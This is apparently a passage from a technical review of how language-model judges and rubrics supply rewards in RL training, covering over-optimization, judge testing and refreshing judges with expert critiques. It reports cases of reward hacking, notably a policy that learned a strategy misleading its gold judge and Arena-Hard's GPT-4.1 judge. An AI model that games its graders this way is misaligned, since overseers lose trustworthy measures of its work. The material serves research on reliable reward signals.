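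### Rules that a judge misses in a long list

Giving a judge the whole rubric at once saves a lot of computation, but it can change the verdict on an individual rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes a response to a parent who asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The response said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked 57 rules, including that one, from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

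In another case, a response urged someone who had been drinking to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as possibly encouraging illegal behavior when it checked only the rule against doing so, but described the advice as safe when it was given all 57 rules.

The inconsistency nearly always makes the judge more lenient with the longer list, and it increased with the number of rules in every model Liao and colleagues tested. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Training the judge further and rewriting the rules to be clearer both made it more consistent.

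Unclear rules are common. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which five models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, to 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the cases.

When two verdicts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. A judge that looks for a single kind of fault could be too strict. In the melatonin and driving cases, though, the stricter verdict looks right, and a policy trained on the lenient one could earn a high reward for dangerous advice.

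These results are compatible with the advantage of whole-rubric ratings in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Those rubrics had at most 20 criteria, and a policy's average score can rise even if the judge misses a few serious violations. Checking 57 rules separately for 100,000 responses would take 5.7 million judgments, compared with 100,000 if the judge rated all the rules together. Another option, which takes fewer judgments than checking every rule separately, is to check individually only the rules whose violation should disqualify a response, and give the judge the remaining criteria together.

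## Testing a judge and training a model against it

To choose between rubrics, judges or ways of combining them, a developer has to test them, and the test takes expert labels that could have gone into training. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often the judge picks the response that the expert preferred. If the judge's accuracy is p and the test has n pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

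p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 8.5 points either way, or roughly 66% to 84%. With 1,000 pairs and the same accuracy, the interval shrinks to about 2.7 points either way.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is a bit easier, because the pairs they agree on don't affect the difference in their scores. Suppose judge A scores 80% and judge B 75% on 100 pairs. They disagree on 25 pairs, and A is right on 15 of those. Two equally good judges would split 25 disagreements at least that unevenly 42% of the time, so the test provides almost no evidence about which is better. If two judges disagree on a fifth of pairs, a developer needs about 600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference. Many of the gains reported for rubrics, critiques and fine-tuning are smaller than 5 points.

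Mistakes in the labels make it even harder to compare judges. If the labels match the expert's considered judgment 84% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 84%, and a real 5-point difference between judges would look like 3.4 points. Asking the expert to judge a few dozen pairs twice gives a rough idea of this maximum score.

Trying many versions also inflates the score of the best one. If a developer tests 20 grading prompts that all have a real accuracy of 75%, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 83% on 100 pairs. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the developer should still set aside some pairs to test the prompt after choosing it. When retraining takes little compute, as it does for a learned rubric, the developer can instead train on four fifths of the labels, test on the rest, and rotate until every label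 has been used for testing.

A hundred labels are enough to reject a bad judge, since 60% accuracy is easy to tell from 80%, but too few to rank several good judges.

### What RewardBench 2 can stand in for

Public benchmarks have far more labels than most developers can buy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished and taken from real chats. Most questions offer one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. The overall score is a plain average of six subsets, so the 102 Ties questions together count as much as the 495 Focus questions. This makes the score less precise than 1,865 prompts would suggest, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way for a strong reward model.

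The wrong responses in RewardBench 2 contain factual errors, break an explicit instruction, reach the wrong answer or go off topic. Malik and colleagues preferred such questions because people's preferences between two acceptable responses are subjective. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to identify and discard judges that miss errors any expert would object to, without using any expert labels. It doesn't measure whether a judge's preferences between acceptable responses match a particular expert's.

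A reward model's benchmark score also predicts its performance much better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes N responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The team then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score made little difference, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and these policies averaged close to 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained with DPO.

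Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

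### Measuring over-optimization

One reason for the mismatch is that a test set is fixed while a policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure carefully what happens as the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Paying people to grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Much later research, including Ye and Benton's, uses the same design.

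They measured the policy's movement by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero if the word probabilities haven't changed and grows as they drift. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in the gold score follows

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

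Here α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β would double both the peak gain and how far the policy can move before the gain starts to shrink. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held for values up to 60,000.

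Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference. The 2,000 figure is out of date because the proxies were GPT-3 models that had to learn to judge almost from scratch. Qwen3-8B gets 74% on RewardBench 2 with no labels and no rubric.

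Penalizing the drift didn't help either. The policy reached the same gold score for a given amount of drift with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

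σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among the policy's responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

If p is 0.01, 500 comparisons support a K of 2.4, and 5,000 support 4.6. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling on the gain by only 39%. Optimizing beyond the supported K can't add anything and may do harm, so a developer with few labels should stop training sooner than one with many.

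I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the model assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside the comparison.

A judge built on a language model does generalize to new responses, so its ceiling could be higher. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) fitted the peak gains well, and much better than M or √M. But the smallest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of only two prompts, whereas an expert's 600 labels would usually cover hundreds of prompts. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

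### Similar agreement, very different policies

Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale, describes an 8-billion-parameter policy that was capable of such manipulation.

The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. About 164,000 of its gradings served as training data for judges built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and received a higher reward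 the closer their score was to gpt-oss-120b's. GRPO mainly taught them to follow the output format.

The researchers measured agreement on 738 test examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score during training |
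|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe over-optimization |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Over-optimization |

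A judge's agreement with the gold judge barely predicts how well policies trained against it will do. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies still over-optimized. The 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement than either 14B judge, and its policies earned very high gold scores. Three of the judges had an agreement of about 86 and produced three different results. A developer with 100 test labels couldn't have told most of these judges apart, and might have picked the wrong judge even with 100,000.

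The rubrics made the judges more accurate, particularly before training, when they raised the 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they didn't stop the over-optimization. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak. A penalty on drift failed to prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

Results improved steadily as the average length of the judge's reasoning rose from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skipping distillation removed the benefit, even though the judge trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned before scoring. The advantage therefore seems to come from copying how the gold judge reasons, rather than from reasoning itself. Reasoning judges also did better than non-reasoning ones when comparing two responses. The reasoning judge was 94.8% accurate and the non-reasoning judge 90.0%, and only the policy trained against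 the non-reasoning judge over-optimized, as measured by the gold score.

A top-scoring policy had learned to write responses that misled the gold judge too, so these results aren't a clear win for reasoning judges. The researchers read more than 100 of the policy's outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge and the prompts were different. The policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, ahead of several far more capable models.

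The rising gold scores therefore reflect over-optimization rather than improvement. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, was itself a proxy for what people want, and its score kept rising as the policy over-optimized it. The reasoning judges reproduced the gold judge more faithfully, apparently including its weaknesses. It is unknown whether they would generally produce better policies by a human standard, but this policy was plainly not better.

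The same doubt applies to every result in which a language model decides whether training worked. It is weaker for short training runs, since the gold scores in this study rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Reading the outputs is an easy safeguard. A thousand more gradings by gpt-oss-120b would not have revealed the problem, but an expert would have noticed it after reading ten of these responses.

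All of this work used large amounts of data. No expert could grade 164,000 responses, let alone write a full chain of reasoning for each. The closest substitute an expert can offer is a written critique, and nobody has tested whether a few hundred critiques give a judge the same advantage as distillation at this scale.

### Accuracy among the best responses

Two judges with equal accuracy can make their mistakes in different places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best responses do most of the damage. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

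e^(reward / β)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, a response with a reward of 1.0 gets 148 times the boost of one with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore rarely writes responses the judge ranks low, so the judge's accuracy in ordering them hardly matters.

The formula for the trained policy's win rate against the original policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one judge reverses the order of the worst half of responses, another reverses the order of the best half, and both rank all other pairs correctly. Each judge gets a quarter of random pairs wrong.

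| Judge | Accuracy on random pairs | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Worst half backwards | 75% | 90% |
| Best half backwards | 75% | 60% |

These figures are for a penalty of β = 0.1, which lets the policy move about as far as picking the best of nine responses would. With a weaker penalty, the win rate for the judge that ranks the best half backwards drops towards 50%, a typical sign of over-optimization. Real judges don't make mistakes this regular, but the example shows why accuracy on random pairs can be a poor guide to how well a judge works in training.

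To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and then refine them by finding what distinguished two strong responses. They measured the rubrics' accuracy separately on response pairs from Qwen3-8B and from its weaker base version, then trained the base version against the rubrics. The last two columns are for medical prompts.

| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
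|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four excellent, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Accuracy on the stronger pairs is below 50% because ties count as mistakes. It mostly rises with policy quality, while accuracy on the weaker pairs changes much less. In the last two rows, the varied pairs gave a better policy despite slightly lower accuracy on stronger responses, which doesn't fit the theory. But with 1,000 pairs, a gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The win rates also come from GPT-4.1's judgments, but scoring with HealthBench's physician-written criteria gives nearly the same order.

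Better rubrics delayed over-optimization in longer runs but didn't eliminate it. Still, the theory suggests that a developer testing a judge could use most of the expert's labels on pairs of strong responses instead of random pairs. Strong responses are often close in quality, though, so the expert will find them harder to judge and the labels will be noisier.

### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

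The format of the verdict also matters. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions and varied how the judge applied each rubric criterion. In one comparison, they tested true-or-false verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10.

In all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than true-or-false judgments did. Yet policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. If a true-or-false judge gives six of eight responses a reward of 0.8, GRPO can't distinguish between those six. Ratings can separate them, even if each rating is a little less reliable.

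The gains were small, typically 0.005 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. Fine distinctions probably help only if the judge can make them with some accuracy.

Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was largest for the weaker judge. This seems to contradict the evidence that reasoning first makes a judge more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's critique is often wrong and then makes the verdict wrong too. Checking all the criteria in one call made judgments less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the weaker judge became more lenient, much as Liao and colleagues found with long lists of rules.

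A judge can also be useful without policy training. When GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each picked the best of several responses from a fixed policy, the average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with 4 responses to 17.2 with 40. This suggests a trial that the developer can run before training. The judge picks from 4, 16 and 64 responses, and the expert compares each pick with a random response, without knowing which is which. If the expert prefers the pick less often with 64 responses than with 4, the judge is being over-optimized. Fifty comparisons have a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a large drop would be detectable. The trial also can't reveal strategies that emerge only after hundreds of training steps, like the one in the Meta and Yale study.

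### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes deliberately and train on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model to find responses that it scores wrongly:

1. The developer takes the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, since earlier work suggests that these influence it most.
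2. A policy trained on the preferences writes a new response to each prompt. At each word, it chooses among its likeliest options the one that the reward model scores lowest. The result should be a good response with a low score.
3. A policy trained on reversed preferences does the opposite, producing bad responses with high scores.
4. The developer keeps only the responses that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original pair, adds them with the correct labels, and retrains the reward model.

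Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets, with 42,537 and about 75,000 pairs, and the search added roughly 10% more pairs. They then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting those words in capitals. The retrained reward models held up better on average than the originals, though slightly worse against capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs in test sets of 512, too few to show that REFORM lowers accuracy.

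The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that the policy trained on the preferences writes good responses and the policy trained on the reversed preferences writes bad ones. This assumption is least reliable when there are few labels. A policy trained on 500 pairs may not have learned the expert's standard, and REFORM would then train the reward model to favor the policy's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could label the new responses instead. This may be better for a developer with a small budget, since each label would go to a response that the reward model probably scores wrongly. Even then, the search covers only responses that the current policies are likely to write, and those responses soon change as a policy is trained.

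## Refreshing the judge with expert feedback during training

If a judge's mistakes change as the policy changes, a developer can repeatedly pause training, have the expert grade the policy's latest outputs, and update the judge before resuming. This approach predates reasoning judges. In 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described updating reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback.

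During training, Ye and Benton used expert feedback to refresh judges that write critiques. They compared several ways to update the judge and counted how many expert gradings each one used.

### The loop and the two tasks

The judge starts as a copy of the policy's own starting model, and training repeats four steps:

1. The judge grades the policy's outputs, and GRPO trains the policy on those grades.
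2. The developer stops when over-optimization begins, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. The expert critiques and scores a sample of the policy's current outputs.
4. The developer uses this feedback to update the judge, and training continues from the current policy.

The policy doesn't change while the expert works, so even slow feedback is current when it arrives. However, the whole run has to wait for it.

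Ye and Benton used a stronger language model as the expert in both of their tasks because human experts would have taken far too long. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on 500 suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert, wrote a detailed critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

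In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment research project and had to plan the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programs for alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 meant the work of a world-class one.

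### Performance gap recovered

To compare methods across the two tasks, Ye and Benton use the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (expert score after training − starting score) / (best expert score − starting score)

Training the policy directly on the expert's scores gives the best score, and took on the order of 100,000 gradings. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that raises the story score by 14 points therefore recovers about 36% of the 39-point gain.

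The best score belongs to the policy trained directly on Claude's scores. Further training made this policy's outputs too alike, so the researchers chose a stopping point by hand, and the score isn't a natural maximum. Claude alone supplied both the training rewards and the final score. In the Meta and Yale study, a policy earned high scores from the gold judge by misleading it, and the policy trained on Claude's scores could have done the same to some degree. Recovering 100% of the gap means matching that policy's score, some of which may not reflect better writing.

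There are two simple alternatives to updating the judge. The first is to train the policy against the untrained judge, using the same grading prompt as the expert. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). It still required some expert grading, because the researchers had the expert score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score fell. The second is to keep the policy's weights fixed and use expert feedback to rewrite its instructions. With hundreds to thousands of gradings, this recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

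### Updating the judge's prompt

The quickest way to update a judge is to change its prompt. For each update, a strong language model read ten outputs with the expert's and the judge's gradings, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the judge's gradings closer to the expert's. It did this 20 times for stories and 10 times for plans. The researchers then tested every rubric against a larger set of expert gradings, kept the best three, and combined their scores. They also had the judge grade each output several times and averaged the results.

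With four rounds of rubrics, the story policy recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. In later rounds the judge gave almost every story close to the top score, so GRPO had little to reinforce, and new rubrics didn't fix this. For plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, but the untrained judge had already reached 39% with its original prompt, so the rubrics added nothing.

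Showing the judge five complete gradings by the expert worked worse than giving it a rubric. Some judges prompted with gradings agreed well with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimized against them sooner.

Ye and Benton also tried a separate grading prompt for each story topic or research proposal, based on two, four or six graded outputs for that task. For stories, task-specific examples recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 gradings, while task-specific rubrics recovered very little. Neither helped for research proposals. In one of the story runs, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and started switching languages.

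These results are less encouraging than the accuracy gains from learned rubrics on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2. Updating the prompt can correct how a judge scores the policy's current stories, but those stories soon change as training continues. After 350 training steps, even judges with newly updated prompts generally agreed with the expert less than they had at the start.

### Advantage correlation

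To choose between rubrics, Ye and Benton needed a way to predict how well a judge would work without running the training. They derived one by asking how a single small training step on the judge's scores changes the expert's average score. For one prompt, the argument goes as follows:

1. The expert's average score is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its expert score.
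2. A training step changes a response's probability by roughly η × probability × judge's advantage, where η is the size of the step. Responses that the judge scores above average become more likely.
3. The expert's average score therefore changes by about η × average of (judge's advantage × expert's score).
4. The judge's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from every expert score makes no difference. The change is then η × average of (judge's advantage × expert's advantage).

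Dividing that last average by the spread of each set of advantages gives an ordinary correlation, between −1 and 1. Averaging this correlation over prompts gives the advantage correlation.

Suppose the judge's advantages for four stories are −15, −5, +5 and +15, and the expert's are −5, −15, +15 and +5. The product of the two advantages is 75 for every story, so the average product is 75. Each set has a variance of 125, so the correlation is 75 / 125 = 0.6. Training on this judge's scores should improve the stories at first.

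The calculation compares only stories written for the same prompt because GRPO does too. If the judge and the expert both give high scores to stories about the sea, their raw scores will correlate across prompts even if the judge can't distinguish good sea stories from bad ones.

Measuring the correlation between the judge's and the expert's grades precisely takes about 1,000 expert gradings. If the true correlation is 0.4, an estimate from 16 stories on one topic will typically be off by about 0.22. Averaging over six topics, or 96 stories, cuts the error to about 0.09, but that is nearly as large as the differences between competing rubrics, which were around 0.1. With 50 topics, or 800 stories, the error falls to about 0.03. The real errors are larger because the judge and the expert agree more closely on some topics than on others.

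The prompting methods based each rubric on only ten gradings but used thousands to compare rubrics and check for over-optimization. Choosing between the rubrics took 800 gradings for stories and 960 for plans, and each check for over-optimization took another 100. Four rounds of 800 would come to 3,200, about the total for the story run, although the researchers could reuse gradings from the checks. A developer with 200 expert judgments could easily write the rubric but would have trouble telling whether it was better than the previous one.

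The correlation is also only a rough guide. Among judges made the same way, those with a higher correlation usually trained better policies. It is less useful for comparing different kinds of judge, since judges prompted with example gradings could have a high correlation and still fail quickly. In later rounds, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive.

This is partly because the derivation covers one small step and treats each response's probability as if it could change independently of the others. When Ye and Benton used the model's actual gradients to predict the expert's score in the same way, they nearly always predicted an improvement, even while the score was falling. They suspect that failures such as incoherence and excessive length appear suddenly, while improvements are gradual.

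### Fine-tuning the judge on critiques

Changing the judge's weights worked much better. In full-trace distillation, the judge learns by SFT to reproduce the expert's entire grading, from the critique to the score. It first trains on a large batch of expert gradings of the untrained policy's outputs, then on a smaller batch at each update, every 250 to 800 training steps.

| What the judge learned from | Gradings for stories | Gap recovered | Gradings for plans | Gap recovered |
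|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradings, heavy | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per update | 100% |
| Full gradings, light | 9,000, then 4,500 | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 | 100% |
| Full gradings, ultra-light | 3,000, then 1,500 | About 80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Its own rewritten gradings | 3,000, then 1,500 | About 80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scores only | 20,000, then 10,000 | Over-optimized within 200 steps of each update | Not reported | Not reported |

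For stories, Ye and Benton put the saving at 3-fold for the heavy version and up to 20-fold for the lighter ones. For plans, it was 10-fold. If 3,000 gradings are 50 times fewer than direct training used, direct training used about 150,000. A 20-fold saving then leaves about 7,500, which would be the first 3,000 plus three updates.

Tripling the data from ultra-light to light made no clear difference, partly because the lighter runs became unstable in their later rounds. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning settings throughout and suggest that tuning them might prevent the instability.

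The method can't simply be scaled down to a few hundred critiques. At first, fine-tuning made the story judge agree with the expert less than it had before training, and it became clearly better only with more examples and repeated passes. Ye and Benton therefore recommend starting with a large batch of 1,000 to 10,000 gradings or more.

Testing each updated judge before using it could help a developer avoid updates that make it worse. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes EvoHIL, a robot-training system that retrains its reward model on successes a human operator has confirmed. Each new version has to pass an accuracy test on held-out examples before the system uses it.

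### Critiques without scores

Copying the expert's gradings word for word also teaches the judge to imitate the expert's style, which is a long way from its own. Context distillation avoids this:

1. The judge reads a story together with the expert's critique of it, and writes its own grading.
2. The developer discards any grading that mentions the critique.
3. The judge learns by SFT to write the remaining gradings from the story alone.

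The researchers used each critique to produce up to three differently worded gradings. With the same number of expert gradings as the ultra-light version, the judge again recovered about 80% of the gap. It did equally well when it saw only the critique, without the expert's score.

That last result is useful for working with people, because experts often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67, and their scores drift from day to day. Context distillation may also suit short human critiques, because the judge would write the full grading itself and use the critique only as guidance. By contrast, a small judge became less accurate when it learned to copy the two-sentence comments in HelpSteer3. Nobody seems to have tested context distillation with short human critiques. Claude's critiques were long and detailed, and a brief comment would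 leave the judge much more to fill in.

The scalar model in the table's last row shows how much the critiques mattered. It had as many expert gradings as the heavy version but learned to predict only the score. Its agreement with the expert recovered sharply after each update, but within 200 training steps the policy was over-optimizing it again.

Ye and Benton conclude that full written feedback is important. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, though, because the scalar model also lost the chance to reason before scoring. A fairer test would use a judge that reasons but reward it only for matching the expert's scores. The Meta and Yale study trained such a judge with reinforcement learning alone, and policies over-optimized it too, which supports the view that the content of the critiques matters. But that study used far more gradings and never refreshed its judges.

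### Choosing what the expert grades

Ye and Benton tested two methods of selecting examples for the judge's prompt, and neither improved the judge's agreement with the expert over random selection, at the start of training or after 350 steps. One method chose the outputs whose scores varied most when the judge graded them ten times. The other chose those where the judge's advantage was furthest from the expert's, so the expert had to grade the whole pool of about 100 first. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than between the averages for the three methods, including random selection.

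Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for scalar reward models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and updated its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeler compared the pair whose winner was most uncertain, a selection rule much like InfoMax.

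For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral", where the choice settles which of the two answers is better.

With this selection, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the result of ordinary training on 200,000. Updating the reward model continually with randomly chosen pairs also beat ordinary training, but by less. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from fitted curves to project a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons.

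The two results are compatible. A prompt has room for only five or ten examples, and how the language model turns them into instructions matters more than which examples it gets. A scalar reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so the benefit of avoiding uninformative ones accumulates. Melikidze and colleagues had found that selecting by uncertainty barely beat random choice, but they trained the final reward model from scratch on the finished dataset. Asghari and colleagues kept training the same reward model, so each pair addressed something that model was still uncertain about.

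The method would be hard to use with a busy expert because training has to wait for each round of feedback, and collecting 20,000 comparisons at 64 per update takes more than 300 rounds. The experiment used a Gemini-based reward model to make all the comparisons and to measure how much the policy had improved.

### Does fresh feedback matter, or just more of it?

Every refresh also gives the judge more data, so a refreshed judge might be better because it has seen more examples. Ye and Benton took the story judges from successive rounds and trained a new policy from scratch against each. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first judge, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, and the later judges did better only after several hundred training steps.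 This suggests that fresh examples helped, but the later judges had also learned from more gradings.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separated the effect of fresh feedback from the effect of more feedback, using scalar reward models. In each of four rounds, a larger reward model, standing in for people, labeled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. Reward models trained only on the latest round's pairs were much harder to over-optimize than the first, even though they had no more data. Training on the pairs from every round worked better still, so old labels are worth keeping.

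The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current models.

Both studies found that an over-optimized policy is hard to repair. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies trained from the previous round's result often stayed bad even with a better reward model, and restarting from the original policy every round worked most reliably. Ye and Benton continued from the current policy, which is why their prompting methods used so many gradings to check for over-optimization. Restarting takes more computation but no more expert time, so a developer with few labels will usually prefer it.

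Robots provide a cleaner test because anyone can see whether a robot has completed its task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports on RLER, which trains a robot using a reward model that predicts its chance of success. Between rounds of training, RLER refits this model to the robot's own attempts. After two rounds, success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. These rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model.

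Refreshing the judge may have mattered less for research plans. Over-optimization was more sudden with Haiku than with Qwen, and further updates often barely improved the judge's agreement with the expert, even in the fine-tuning runs that recovered the whole gap. Ye and Benton don't report a run in which the fine-tuned Haiku judge stayed fixed, so much of the gain could have come from the first 3,000 gradings.

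### From a model expert to a human one

The experiments cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Runs with identical data but different random seeds varied noticeably, so the difference between 35% and 39% for plans is weak evidence that one method is better. The differences between 8%, 35% and 80% for stories are much too large to be due to chance.

Using a language model as the expert probably made the problem easier in some ways. Claude Opus 4.1 and the untrained judge both had instructions to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. A human expert's tastes aren't written down, so the judge would have to learn them from the feedback. In the research task, Haiku and its expert came from the same developer and may well have shared many opinions about good plans. But a human expert could talk to the developer, correct a rubric by hand and notice a strange new habit after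 reading a few outputs.

At an hour each, 7,500 critiques would take one person nearly four years. At ten minutes each, they would take 1,250 hours, which a team of ten could finish in about three weeks. That much work is realistic for a large AI developer but not for most others.

No one seems to have published a replication with human experts. The closest work is *VeriFine* (2026), on models that explain driving decisions. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, VeriFine revises the judge whenever the policy stops improving. An AI agent edits the judge's rubric and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's scores then had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, instead of 0.55. With the same amount of training, the policy scored 83 instead of 68.

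*VeriFine* measures the policy's progress with a separate judge that never changes and never supplies the reward for these policies. This judge compares each explanation with an expert-checked reference. Training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting this judge, so an improvement in its scores is more believable than a rise in the training reward. But the fixed judge was trained on scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so it could share some of the training judge's blind spots.

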